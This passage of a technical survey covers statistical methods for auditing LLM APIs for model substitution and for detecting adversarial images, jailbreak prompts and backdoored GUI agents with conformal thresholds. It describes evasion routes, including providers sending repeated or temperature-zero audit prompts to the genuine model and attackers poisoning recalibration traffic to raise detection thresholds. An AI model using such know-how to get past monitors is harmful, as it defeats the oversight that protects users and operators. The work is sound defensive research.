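A dishonest provider that notices it has received the same prompt ten times could send those requests to the genuine model. To avoid this, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send 100 ordinary user prompts once each and generate 100 reference responses to every prompt. They score each response by its log-rank. At each position, the reference model ranks all tokens by probability, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that appeared.

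For each prompt, r is the fraction of reference responses that score below the API's response, with ties broken at random. If the API serves the reference model, the n values of r should be close to uniform between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far the sorted values depart from even spacing:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ( (2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎ )².

Zhu and colleagues don't specify whether their critical values are asymptotic or simulated. The choice hardly matters at n = 100, where the 5% critical value is about 0.460 and the asymptotic value is 0.461.

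The values of r are only approximately uniform. With 100 reference responses and no ties, r can take only 101 values. This adds about 0.003 to ω² on average for 100 prompts, which is negligible, but half of that grows in proportion to the number of prompts. With 100,000 prompts the addition would be about 1.65, and the test would reject practically every honest provider. Counting the API's response as one of the 101 responses and placing r at random within its share of the interval makes the values exactly uniform. Simulated critical values then make the test exact for any number of prompts.

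Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests answered by a substitute model from none to all and averaged each test's detection rate over that range. For 4-bit versions of three models, their test averaged between 39% and 64%, and the MMD test between 21% and 63%. For 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, their test averaged about 5%, the same as the nominal false-alarm rate.

### Honest providers that fail the test

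Exact p-values control false alarms only if the API's distribution is identical to the reference. This null hypothesis is usually false even for honest providers. Different chips add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding and slightly alters token probabilities. When Zhu and colleagues compared the same models on two types of graphics processor at α = 5%, the rank test rejected 6% to 9% of the time and the MMD test 8% to 14%. In another comparison, the MMD test rejected every time because the provider's software dropped the space at the start of each response. Restoring the space cut the rejection rate to 21%.

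More samples make this problem worse. Suppose the reference answers "yes" to a question 50% of the time, and rounding raises this to 51% at an honest provider. A two-sided test at the 5% level rejects 7% of the time with 1,000 answers from each side, 29% with 10,000 and 99% with 100,000. The distributions do differ, but a customer would not care about the difference.

*Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) shows that a prompt change as minor as the dots in a person's name can also lead to rejection when there are many responses. It proposes a test that treats a set of equivalent prompts as benign and has an asymptotic guarantee.

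### Comparing tool choices

Another approach is to measure something that harmless changes rarely affect. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measures which tool a model chooses when several would do the same job, such as three calendar functions with different names. It collects 50 choices in each of 20 situations and compares their frequencies with those of a reference copy. The test statistic is the sum of squared differences, and the threshold comes from shuffling the choices within each situation. If the queries are independent and the strict null holds, the test controls false alarms at any sample size.

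The test distinguished all 630 pairs formed from 36 models. Wang and colleagues also gave unchanged models various system prompts and counted how many each test rejected at α = 5%:

| System prompt added to an unchanged model | Model Equality Testing | Rank test | AgentProv |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single space | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
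| Customer-service instructions (about 50 tokens) | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Safety policy | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Instructions for an agent framework | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

The system prompts change the distribution of text, so the two text-based tests correctly rejected the strict null, although Wang and colleagues call these rejections false positives. They also ran Model Equality Testing with 50 completions per prompt, five times as many as in its main simulations, which makes it more sensitive to harmless changes.

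Because AgentProv is less sensitive, it accepted a 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B that both text-based tests rejected. It also accepted an endpoint that answered half the requests with GPT-4o and the rest with the cheaper GPT-4o mini.

The test may be more conservative than its theory implies. Across 864 comparisons of models with themselves, it raised one false alarm, while an exact test at the 5% level would average 43. The comparisons share data, but that does not change the expected number. One possible cause is that Wang and colleagues use fixed seeds to randomise the order in which the model receives the tools. If both samples use the same sequence of orders, they will resemble each other more than shuffled samples do.

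Of nine commercial endpoints, AgentProv accepted seven, the rank test accepted two, and Model Equality Testing accepted one. Nobody outside the providers knows which verdicts are correct.

### Fixing the random seed

Much of the difficulty comes from randomness in the text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) removes most of this randomness by using the same random seed as the provider. Many systems choose a token by adding random noise to each token's score and picking the highest total. With the seed, the auditor can recreate the noise and compute which token the reference model would have chosen.

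Suppose the totals are 2.4 for token A, 2.3 for B and 0.3 for C, so the reference chooses A. If the provider returned B, the margin is 0.1, which rounding could explain, while C would give a margin of 2.1. DiFR caps the largest margins, then averages all the margins over many tokens. More than 98% of tokens from honest providers match the reference exactly. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of three models to check, 300 tokens were enough to separate a 4-bit version from honest deployments almost perfectly. Reliably detecting quantisation of only the model's short-term cache took several thousand tokens.

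DiFR has no formula for its null distribution, so Karvonen and colleagues set the threshold from honest runs on several combinations of hardware and software. Choosing which combinations to include requires judgement. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an honest run with a different software library had an average margin of 0.06, higher than the 4-bit version's 0.05. They excluded that library from the main pool, leaving four honest set-ups.

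When a provider uses unfamiliar hardware, calibration depends on the number of set-ups sampled, not the number of tokens. Even hundreds of thousands of tokens from four set-ups provide little information about a fifth. Even if set-ups were exchangeable, the rank rule with four of them could not support a significance level below 1/5.

The method also requires the provider to reveal its sampling procedure and accept a seed. If the provider doesn't, an auditor can remove the noise by setting the temperature to zero, but a dishonest provider could use the genuine model only for such requests. Karvonen and colleagues tested five public Llama 3.1 8B services at temperature zero. Two of the services that differed from the reference used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the difference.

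### A threshold for many honest set-ups

For each experiment, *API-TAIL* (2026) explicitly lists 16 to 19 configurations that it treats as honest, with different temperatures, system prompts and other settings, and simulates 2,000 audits under each. The test statistic is the number of responses that remain very improbable under the claimed model after a temperature adjustment for the whole batch. The threshold is the highest of the configurations' 95th percentiles, so the false-alarm rate is at most 5% for every listed configuration, apart from simulation error. On 26 real endpoints that appeared honest, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%.

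A broader null hypothesis makes cheating harder to detect. With thresholds set this way and 200 requests, adapted versions of Model Equality Testing and the rank test never detected a provider that substituted another model for 10% of requests. *API-TAIL* reports detection rates of 33% to 100% for its own method against the main substitutes, but in one setting the method never detected an older Qwen model at this substitution rate, even with 400 requests.

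### Thirty endpoints tested every month

If an auditor tests 30 honest endpoints every month at α = 5%, and the strict null holds for all of them, the auditor should expect 1.5 false alarms a month, or 18 a year. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a given month is 79%. Each endpoint has a 46% chance of being flagged at least once during the year, so about 14 of the 30 honest providers would be accused. Collecting more responses for each test does not change these numbers, because α stays the same.

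Dividing α by 30 limits the chance of any false alarm to 5% a month, but over a year the chance is still about 45%. To keep it below 5% for the year, the auditor has to divide α by all 360 tests, which gives a level of 0.014% per test. A valid simulated p-value that low requires at least 7,199 simulations. These require no further API calls, but the stricter threshold reduces detection. For a roughly Gaussian statistic, a test that detects an altered model 80% of the time at the 5% level would detect it about 13% of the time at the 0.014% level, and restoring the 80% would take about three times as many responses. An audit with no end date needs a sequential method, such as the e-processes used for watermarks.

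A cheaper option is to retest each flagged endpoint on fresh responses and report it only if both tests reject. This lowers the expected number of false accusations from 18 a year to 0.9. The auditor should also draw new reference responses for each test. Sharing one reference sample among all 30 endpoints leaves the average number of false alarms unchanged, but an unusual sample could cause false alarms for many providers in the same month.

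Neither correction helps when an honest provider's hardware or system prompt shifts the output distribution. The endpoint may then fail the retest and keep failing every month, so repeated rejections are strong evidence that the distribution differs, but not that the provider is cheating.

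## Flagging single inputs as anomalous, adversarial or jailbreaks

An API audit can collect hundreds of responses before deciding, but a filter in front of a deployed model has to judge each image, prompt or screenshot as it arrives. Such filters usually compute a suspicion score for the input and compare it with the scores of a calibration set of benign inputs. Setting the threshold by rank among the benign scores bounds the false-alarm rate at every sample size and for any scoring function. This bound holds on average over calibration sets, and with few calibration points the false-alarm rate for a particular set can be twice the nominal level.

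### The split-conformal threshold

The operator splits the benign data in two, builds the scoring function from one part and keeps the other as the calibration set. This keeps calibration scores exchangeable with the scores of new benign inputs, since the function was built without either. Let S₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ S₍ₙ₎ be the n calibration scores in increasing order. The threshold is the k-th smallest, with

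k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The detector raises an alarm when a new score is greater than S₍ₖ₎. At most n − k calibration scores are then as high as the new one, so the conformal p-value is at most (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1), which is at most α. By the rank lemma, a benign input triggers an alarm with probability at most α. For example, with 200 calibration scores and α = 5%, k is 191. The threshold is the tenth-highest score, and the average false-alarm rate is 10/201, or 4.98%.

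If k is greater than n, the calibration set has no score high enough to serve as the threshold, and the detector never raises an alarm. This happens whenever n is below 1/α − 1. An α of 5% needs at least 19 benign examples, 1% needs 99, and 10⁻⁶ needs 999,999. A watermark detector can use a formula to set its threshold for an α of 10⁻⁶, without any benign examples.

Adding scores beyond the minimum number lowers the average rate below α until the threshold moves down to the next-highest score. With 150 scores and α = 1%, the threshold is still the highest score, and the average rate is 0.66%. It returns to exactly 1% at 199 scores, when the second-highest score becomes the threshold.

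### How far one calibration set can be off

Suppose the benign scores are independent and have a continuous distribution function F. The false-alarm rate of the finished detector on future benign inputs is

R = 1 − F(S₍ₖ₎).

Whatever F is, the values F(S₁), …, F(Sₙ) are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. F(S₍ₖ₎) is the k-th smallest of these n values, so it follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution, and R follows a Beta(n + 1 − k, k) distribution. The mean of R is (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1), matching the marginal guarantee.

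Tail probabilities follow from counting. R exceeds x when at most n − k of the calibration scores fall in the top fraction x of the benign distribution, so

Pr(R > x) = Pr(Binomial(n, x) ≤ n − k).

With n = 100 and α = 5%, for instance, n − k is 4. On average, ten of the 100 scores come from the top 10% of the benign distribution. If four or fewer do, the threshold falls below that top 10%, so the false-alarm rate exceeds 10%.

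| Calibration scores n (α = 5%) | Average rate | Chance that R > 5% | Chance that R > 7.5% | Chance that R > 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.8% | 36% | 21% | 12% |
| 100 | 5.0% | 44% | 12% | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 5.0% | 48% | under 0.1% | practically 0 |

As the number of scores n grows, the chance that the rate R exceeds 5% approaches one half, because the distribution of R tightens around 5% from both sides. More data reduce the size of any excess but do not make one less likely. Bates and colleagues note that the spread of R relative to its mean is roughly proportional to 1/√(nα). A relative spread of 10% therefore requires about 2,000 scores at α = 5% but about 100,000 at α = 0.1%.

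### A threshold that holds for the set in hand

The same counting argument gives a calibration-conditional threshold. If the operator uses the j-th highest calibration score, the false-alarm rate exceeds α with probability Pr(Binomial(n, α) ≤ j − 1). The operator picks the largest j for which this probability is at most δ.

The fewest calibration points are needed when j = 1, where the threshold is the highest calibration score. The false-positive rate then exceeds α only if all n scores fall below the top fraction α of the benign distribution, which happens with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. Keeping the rate at or below 0.1% with 95% confidence requires 0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n must be at least 2,995. The marginal threshold needs only 999 points, but with that many the realised rate exceeds 0.1% in 37% of calibration draws.

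The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality can also be used to set the threshold. The operator subtracts the inequality's error margin, √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), from α and chooses a threshold so that at most the resulting fraction of calibration scores exceeds it. Keeping the false-positive rate to 0.1% with 95% confidence then takes about 1.8 million calibration points, some 600 times as many as the order-statistic calculation requires.

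DKW needs more points than order statistics because it covers every threshold at once with the same margin. The share of scores above a threshold fluctuates most near the median and much less in the tail, where detectors operate. The number of points needed grows like 1/α² with DKW and like 1/α with order statistics.

The next table shows the average false-alarm rate of each threshold when α and δ are both 5%. A lower rate means a higher threshold and more missed attacks.

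| Calibration scores n | Marginal threshold | Order statistic | DKW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.8% | no alarms | no alarms |
| 100 | 5.0% | 2.0% | no alarms |
| 1,000 | 5.0% | 3.9% | 0.8% |
| 10,000 | 5.0% | 4.6% | 3.6% |

Suppose benign scores are Gaussian and attack scores have the same spread but a mean three standard deviations higher. With 1,000 calibration scores, the marginal threshold catches about 91% of attacks, the order-statistic threshold 89% and the DKW threshold 72%. Using order statistics therefore gives the operator a guarantee for the particular calibration set while catching only about two percentage points fewer attacks than the marginal threshold.

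### Many inputs, one calibration set

A filter compares thousands of inputs with the same calibration scores, so its errors are correlated. With 100 calibration scores and α = 5%, 1,000 benign inputs trigger about 50 false alarms on average, with a standard deviation of about 22. The standard deviation would be about 7 if each input had its own calibration set.

Bates and colleagues show that any two benign p-values from the same calibration set of n points have a correlation of 1/(n + 2), even after transformation. These small correlations add up when a test combines many p-values. Fisher's method, a standard way to test whether a batch contains any outliers, sums −2 ln p over the batch and compares the total with a chi-square distribution. When the batch is three times as large as the calibration set, a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% becomes an actual rate of 20.5% in the large-sample limit.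 For the worst 10% of calibration sets, the rate is at least 71.7%.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more robust and aims to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of benign inputs among those flagged. Given m p-values, it finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most iα/m, and flags the inputs with the i smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that it keeps the false discovery rate below α when the p-values are computed from the same calibration set, but this guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets.

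The floor on conformal p-values also limits this procedure. With 1,000 inputs, 1,000 calibration scores and a target of 10%, it flags either no inputs or at least ten. Flagging a single attack among 1,000 inputs would require at least 9,999 calibration scores.

The guarantee extends to one particular calibration set only if the p-values are valid at all levels simultaneously, because the procedure chooses its cut-off after seeing them. Bates and colleagues replace each p-value with a larger one so that this condition holds with probability 1 − δ. For n = 1,000 and δ = 10%, their adjustment based on the Simes inequality raises the smallest p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046. This is twice the 0.0023 given by a bound for that p-value alone. The DKW inequality would raise it to about 0.04, although their paper gives more than 0.1.

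They compared the two kinds of p-value on public outlier-detection data, with up to 2,000 calibration points and test sets containing 10% outliers. They set the target false discovery rate to 20% and δ to 10%, and computed the adjustment by simulation. Each cell below gives the marginal result, then the calibration-conditional one.

| Data set | Average false discovery rate | 90th percentile over data splits | Average detection rate |
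|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-card fraud | 19.1% / 16.2% | 22.8% / 20.2% | 67.9% / 61.1% |
| Mammography | 18.7% / 5.6% | 28.6% / 17.0% | 17.6% / 5.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 20.2% / 5.2% | 26.6% / 17.3% | 41.7% / 9.6% |
| Space-shuttle sensors | 19.6% / 16.3% | 22.8% / 19.8% | 98.1% / 98.0% |

Marginal p-values met the target error rate on average but exceeded it in the worst tenth of splits. The adjusted p-values lowered the 90th percentile of the error rate to about 20% or less. The adjustment removed almost no detections on the shuttle data, where outliers are easy to find, but more than three quarters of them on the digits.

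### Several scores for one input

No single score catches every kind of unusual input, so a designer may want to combine several. Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, do this with a calibration-conditional guarantee. Their aim is to flag inputs on which a classifier's output is untrustworthy. They compute K scores, convert each to a conformal p-value, and raise an alarm if, for any i, the i-th smallest p-value is at most

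αi / (K·C), with C = (1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K).

The sum in C accounts for any dependence between the scores, which all come from the same input. The factor 1 + ε allows for a calibration set that is unrepresentative by chance. The Beta distribution determines how large that set must be to keep the false-alarm rate below α with probability 1 − δ.

In one experiment, the task was to flag images from four other collections when they were given to a DenseNet classifier trained on CIFAR-10. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the energy score, which is computed from the classifier's outputs, detected between 95% and 97% of the images from three collections but only 42% of the house numbers in SVHN. A combination of nine scores detected between 94.6% and 97.8% of the images in each of the four collections.

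Magesh and colleagues used 5,000 calibration images, and the measured false-alarm rates stayed below the theoretical limit. However, the guarantee can require more images, such as about 10,600 for 11 scores (the number they used for a ResNet34 classifier) with α = 10%, ε = 1 and δ = 10%. A larger ε reduces the number of images required but makes the test more conservative.

### When benign inputs change

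Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, use the split-conformal threshold to detect adversarial images. They found that adversarial changes often grow abruptly at a few of the classifier's layers. Their detector uses small networks, trained on benign images, to reconstruct the outputs of earlier layers from the last layer's output. Large reconstruction errors concentrated in a few layers raise the first score. The second score measures how much a slight transformation of the image changes the prediction, relative to how much it changes the classifier's internal features. The final score combines the two.

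For a CIFAR-10 classifier, they trained the detector on 40,000 benign images, used another 5,000 to put the two scores on a common scale, and used a third group of 5,000 to set the threshold. At α = 5%, the false-alarm rate on 5,000 further images was 5.58%. The Beta law and the limited number of test images together give this measured rate a standard deviation of about 0.44 percentage points, so the excess of 0.58 points is consistent with chance.

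They also redrew smaller calibration sets 100 times. With 100 images, the false-alarm rate had a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points, close to the 2.1 expected under the Beta law, and 5% of the draws gave a rate of about 8.3% or more. With 1,000 images, the standard deviation was 0.59 points, below the expected 0.69, partly because all the draws came from the same 5,000 images and therefore overlapped.

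Changes in the benign images affected the false-positive rate far more than the size of the calibration set did. With a threshold set on ordinary images, the detector flagged 35% of benign images with added noise and 79% of pixelated ones. Small changes in brightness and contrast made little difference. Resetting the threshold using benign images with the same alteration brought the rate back to between 4.5% and 5.4% in all five cases tested. The scoring function did not need to change, because the guarantee only requires calibration images that resemble those in use.

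The detection rate depends heavily on what the attacker knows. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector caught 99.3% of images from a standard attack. Against an attack that also tried to lower the detector's score, the classifier correctly labeled or the detector flagged only 21% to 23% of images. With a classifier trained to resist adversarial images, that share was above 93%.

### Accumulating evidence over a stream of prompts

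In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) test a stream of jailbreak prompts to a language model. Their null hypothesis is that the prompts come from an attack method the operator already knows, not that they are harmless. An alarm means that a new method may be in use and that existing defences may not cover it.

The detector keeps a separate calibration set for each known method and scores a prompt by how far the model's internal representation of it lies from that method's average. This gives one conformal p-value per known method. A prompt from one known method will usually have small p-values for the others, so the detector raises an alarm only if it finds evidence against every known method.

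One version, Persist-3, averages −ln p over the last ten prompts for each method and takes the smallest average. It raises an alarm when this average exceeds the threshold for three prompts in a row. Another version, SR-DKW, adds a DKW margin to each p-value and accumulates evidence over the whole stream.

Each p-value is marginally valid for one prompt, but this guarantee does not extend to the stream, because the detector checks repeatedly and all its p-values for one method depend on the same calibration set. Qian and colleagues derive a separate bound for Persist-3 from Hoeffding's inequality, but it is loose. For a method with 100 calibration prompts and a threshold of 2.386, which they select in one set-up, the bound on the probability of a false alarm at any one prompt is about 13%. They therefore choose thresholds on validation streams from known methods, and state that the bounds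 do not guarantee an alarm rate for a threshold chosen this way.

In the main experiment, they limited the false-alarm rate on validation streams to 1% and tested each detector on streams of 1,000 prompts. Neither Persist-3 nor SR-DKW raised an alarm on any of 1,835 streams from a single known method. A version of SR-DKW without the DKW margin raised eight alarms, a rate of 0.4%. Among streams that switched to an unknown method, Persist-3 detected 46%, SR-DKW 65% and the version without the margin 72%.

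The dependence that invalidates Fisher's method may also explain the eight alarms. If a calibration set has unusually low scores, every later p-value is too small, and a running total magnifies the error. The DKW margin protects against this but lowers detection by seven percentage points. If the streams were independent, zero alarms in 1,835 of them would be compatible with an alarm rate of up to 0.2%, but they reuse a limited pool of prompts, so the evidence is weaker.

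Unknown attack methods were hardest to detect when they resembled a known one. Across 11 methods, the detection rate had a correlation of 0.98 with the distance to the nearest known method. In a replay of recorded attacks, adding one of the detectors to an existing prompt filter blocked a further 7 to 10% of the jailbreaks that had originally succeeded.

### Tied scores

The Beta law assumes continuous scores, but many detectors give the same score to a large share of benign inputs. The split-conformal rule remains valid with these ties because it raises an alarm only when a score is strictly above the threshold. Ties can only lower the false-alarm rate, sometimes to zero.

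*IDEA* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses a score that has many ties by design. The detector protects GUI agents, which are models that operate a phone or computer by reading screenshots and choosing where to click. A backdoored agent behaves normally until a hidden trigger appears on the screen. Before each action, IDEA changes the user's instruction, blurs parts of the screenshot, and measures how much each change affects the agent's internal state. The instruction should control the action in a normal step, but a region of the screen may control it in a triggered one.

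Running these checks at every step would roughly double the agent's response time, so IDEA runs them only when the agent's internal state is unusual, which happens on about 5% of clean steps. All other steps get a score of minus infinity, so about 95% of the calibration scores are tied. With 300 calibration steps and α = 1%, the threshold is the third-highest score. About 15 of the scores are finite, so the ties do not affect the threshold.

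Ties at the top of the range are more harmful. If 3% of clean inputs get the highest possible score, that score becomes the threshold at α = 1%, and no input can exceed it. For this reason, two of the methods that Kou and colleagues tested for comparison never raised an alarm. Breaking ties at random would restore a false-alarm rate of 1%, but the detector would flag only a third of the attacks that reach the highest score.

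With α = 1%, IDEA detected between 90% and 100% of activations for five kinds of trigger in a three-billion-parameter agent. On two backdoored agents not used to design it, it detected 97.5% and 88.3%. The average false-alarm rate in the main experiment was between 0.6% and 0.8%, but the highest in any of 20 random data splits was 2.3% (7 of 298 steps). This is unsurprising because, under the Beta law, about 6% of calibration sets with 300 steps have a true false-alarm rate above 2%.

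IDEA models the agent's normal internal state from one group of clean steps. It splits a second group about equally between fitting the rest of the score and setting the threshold, so only about half of that group counts towards the minimum of 99. Kou and colleagues therefore say that fewer than 200 steps in the second group cannot certify a 1% rate. At α = 0.5%, the threshold depended on only one or two calibration scores, and detection of the hardest trigger fell from 90% to 57%.

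Steps from the same application also resemble each other. The 1,526 distinct test steps come from 427 applications, and the calibration steps are also grouped by application. A step from a new application is therefore not strictly exchangeable with the calibration steps, and the calibration set carries less information than the same number of independent steps would. When Kou and colleagues resampled whole applications, the upper end of the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate exceeded 1% for three of the five triggers.

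The guarantee also covers only the average false-alarm rate over benign inputs. All of IDEA's false alarms fall on clean steps with an unusual internal state, and it flags about one in seven of those. A user whose ordinary work involves unusual screens could therefore see a false-alarm rate far above 1%.

### Contaminated calibration data

Benign data collected from real traffic may contain undetected attacks. These attacks tend to have high scores, so they raise a rank-based threshold and often make the detector conservative.

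Suppose a calibration set of 1,000 scores contains r attacks, all with higher scores than any benign input. At α = 1%, the threshold is the tenth-highest score. With r = 5, this is the fifth-highest benign score, and the average false-alarm rate falls to 0.5%. With r = 20, the threshold is an attack's score, so the detector raises no false alarms but catches only 10/21, or 48%, of new attacks of the same kind. With r = 50, it catches 20%.

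Contamination with low scores has the opposite effect, but a bound limits the damage. An alarm requires that fewer than j calibration scores are as high as the new one, where j = n + 1 − k, so fewer than j of the n − r clean scores can be that high. If the new benign score is exchangeable with the clean ones, the rank lemma gives a false-alarm rate of at most

j / (n − r + 1),

whatever scores the other r examples have. With n = 1,000, α = 5% and 100 contaminated examples, the limit is 50/901, or 5.5%. This assumes that the contaminated data played no part in building the scoring function. A two-sample test such as the MMD is less forgiving, since contamination can make its reference batch differ from benign traffic and so cause false alarms.

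The bound covers adding examples to the calibration set, but not removing benign ones. If an attacker, or an operator trying to clean the data, discards benign inputs because they have high scores, the remaining scores are no longer exchangeable with those of new benign inputs, and the threshold is too low.

Attackers can also break exchangeability indirectly, by influencing the traffic that an operator regularly uses for recalibration. This lets them gradually raise the threshold until their own inputs pass. Monitoring the alarm rate will not reveal the problem, because false alarms do not increase. Recalibrating only on data from a trusted source reduces this risk, but such data may differ from current traffic, which can raise the false-alarm rate.

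## Certifying an image-forensics filter with 200 calibration points

A conformal threshold limits how many benign inputs a filter flags, but not how many attacks it lets through. An operator who has labelled examples of both genuine and fake images can limit the share of fakes among the images the filter accepts. In *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, Zhou and Wang (2026) test several ways of doing this on detectors of AI-generated images and of faulty machines.

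### Selective risk and coverage

The filter gives each image a suspicion score s and accepts the image as genuine if s is at most a threshold λ. Otherwise it abstains, for example by passing the image to a human examiner. Let y be 1 for a fake and 0 for a genuine image. Then

selective risk R(λ) = Pr(y = 1 | s ≤ λ), and coverage C(λ) = Pr(s ≤ λ).

Selective risk is the error rate among accepted images, and coverage is the share of images accepted. Here α is the limit on selective risk, not on false alarms. The operator wants a calibration-conditional guarantee that the selective risk R(λ) is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ. A filter that accepts nothing meets any limit, so the guarantee is useful only if coverage is reasonably high.

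The false-alarm rate depends only on genuine images, while selective risk also depends on how common fakes are. A filter that accepts 90% of genuine images and 10% of fakes has a false-alarm rate of 10% whatever the mix. If one upload in ten is fake, 1.2% of accepted images are fake, but if half of all uploads are fake, the figure is 10%. A certificate for selective risk can therefore stop holding when fakes become more common, even if genuine and fake images each look the same as before.

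*Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (Basu, 2026) bounds a weaker quantity, the probability that an input is both accepted and wrong. This equals selective risk times coverage, so a filter that accepts 20% of images would meet a 10% limit even if half of the accepted images were fake.

### Four estimates of the error rate

Each rule in the study sorts the n calibration scores and treats every score as a candidate threshold. A threshold at the k-th smallest score accepts k calibration images, e of them fake, so the observed error rate is p̂ = e/k. The rule estimates the selective risk from e and k, then picks the most permissive threshold whose estimate is at most α. If no candidate qualifies, the filter accepts nothing.

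The uncorrected rule uses p̂ itself. Zhou and Wang describe this as common practice, although it has no guarantee. The rule favours thresholds at which the calibration set happens to contain few fakes, so the true error rate is often higher than the observed one.

Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin to the observed rate:

p̂ + √( ln(1/δ′) / (2k) ),

where δ′ is the failure probability allowed for one threshold. As with watermarks, this margin ignores the variance, so it is much wider than necessary when errors are rare.

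The Clopper–Pearson bound uses the binomial distribution directly. It is the rate b that solves

Pr(Binomial(k, b) ≤ e) = δ′.

If the true rate of fakes among accepted images were above b, the probability of seeing so few in the sample would be below δ′. With two fakes among 100 accepted images and δ′ = 0.05%, the Clopper–Pearson bound is 11.5% and the Hoeffding bound is 21.5%.

The fourth rule comes from Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*. To test whether the error rate could be as high as R, imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets, image by image, that fakes are rarer than that. After t images the gambler has

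K(R) = (1 − ν₁(y₁ − R)) × … × (1 − νₜ(yₜ − R)),

where each stake νᵢ depends only on earlier images. With R = 10% and a stake of 1, a genuine image raises the gambler's wealth by 10% and a fake cuts it by 90%. If the true rate is R or higher, the expected wealth never grows, so by Ville's inequality it reaches 1/δ′ with probability at most δ′. The upper bound is the smallest R at which the wealth passes 1/δ′. The images must come in random order, because sorting them by score would tend to put the fakes last and make the game unfair.

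The betting bound also works for partial errors, such as the fraction of an image that a model labels wrongly. For binary errors, Clopper–Pearson is tighter. In a simulation with 200 observations, a true rate of 10% and δ = 5%, the average upper bound was 14.3% for Clopper–Pearson, 15.6% for betting and 18.7% for Hoeffding. Basu states that the betting bound is provably tighter than Clopper–Pearson. This conflicts with the simulation and with the advice of Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021), to always use Clopper–Pearson, the exact binomial bound, for binary errors.

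Bates and colleagues also tried a bound based on the central limit theorem. Its guarantee is only asymptotic, and it often failed when errors were rare, unless the sample was large. For example, if 1% of accepted images are fake, a sample of 100 contains no fakes 37% of the time. The estimated standard deviation and the upper bound are then both zero, so a bound designed to fail 10% of the time fails 37% of the time.

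### The cost of searching for a threshold

When a search covers n thresholds, any of the n bounds can fail, and the search tends to pick thresholds whose bounds are too low. Zhou and Wang therefore divide δ equally among the thresholds (the Bonferroni correction), so each bound may fail with probability at most δ′ = δ/n. With n = 200 and δ = 10%, δ′ is 0.05%.

The correction must cover everything the operator tries. *ShiftGuard* (2026), which certifies image classifiers, fixes its candidate thresholds before using any calibration labels. Its correction covers every combination of method, threshold and calibration size, so the operator can choose freely among them afterwards.

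Neighbouring thresholds accept nearly the same images, so a Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) uses a binary search over the thresholds and divides δ among its steps, which takes eight tests instead of 200 for 200 scores. The proof treats the tested thresholds as fixed, but each one depends on the outcome of the previous step, so a rigorous proof would need a larger correction.

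In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) describe a method that avoids the multiple-testing correction. The operator fixes the order of the thresholds in advance, starting with the most promising, runs each test at the full level δ and stops at the first failure. The starting point matters because a very strict threshold accepts too few calibration images to pass. In an ImageNet experiment, they excluded thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 images.

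### How many clean images a certificate needs

The best possible calibration result is a run of k accepted images with no fakes. Setting p̂ = 0 in the Hoeffding bound and requiring it to be at most α gives

k ≥ ln(1/δ′) / (2α²).

For Clopper–Pearson, the probability of no fakes at rate b is (1 − b)ᵏ, so the condition is (1 − α)ᵏ ≤ δ′, or

k ≥ ln(1/δ′) / ln(1/(1 − α)).

With n = 200 and δ = 10%, ln(1/δ′) = ln 2,000 ≈ 7.60. At α = 10%, the Hoeffding bound requires 380.05 clean images, which the paper rounds to 380, and Clopper–Pearson requires 73. The calibration set has only 200 images, so the Hoeffding bound cannot certify α = 10% even for a perfect detector.

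| Budget α | Hoeffding | Betting | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,521 | about 157 | 149 |
| 10% | 381 | about 80 | 73 |
| 20% | 96 | about 42 | 35 |

Hoeffding needs roughly 1/(2α) times as many clean images as Clopper–Pearson, so its disadvantage grows as the budget α shrinks. Betting needs slightly more images than Clopper–Pearson because the rule caps the stakes at 1. Staking all the wealth on each image would match Clopper–Pearson if every image were clean, but the first fake would reduce the wealth to zero.

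Most of the 73 images pay for the search. If the operator tested one threshold chosen in advance, 22 clean images would be enough.

### Results on synthetic scores

Zhou and Wang first drew synthetic scores from Gaussian distributions, with fakes scoring 1.5 standard deviations higher on average. They set each threshold on 200 calibration points, measured the error rate on 5,000 test points, and repeated this 100 times with δ = 10%. The table gives the average coverage of each rule and, for the uncorrected rule, the share of trials in which the test error rate exceeded the budget.

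| Share of fakes | Budget α | Uncorrected: coverage (over budget) | Hoeffding | Betting | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 85% (49%) | 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 10% | 98% (9%) | 0 | 49.4% | 54.5% |
| 10% | 20% | 99% (0%) | 76.2% | 96.9% | 98.7% |
| 30% | 5% | 40% (73%) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
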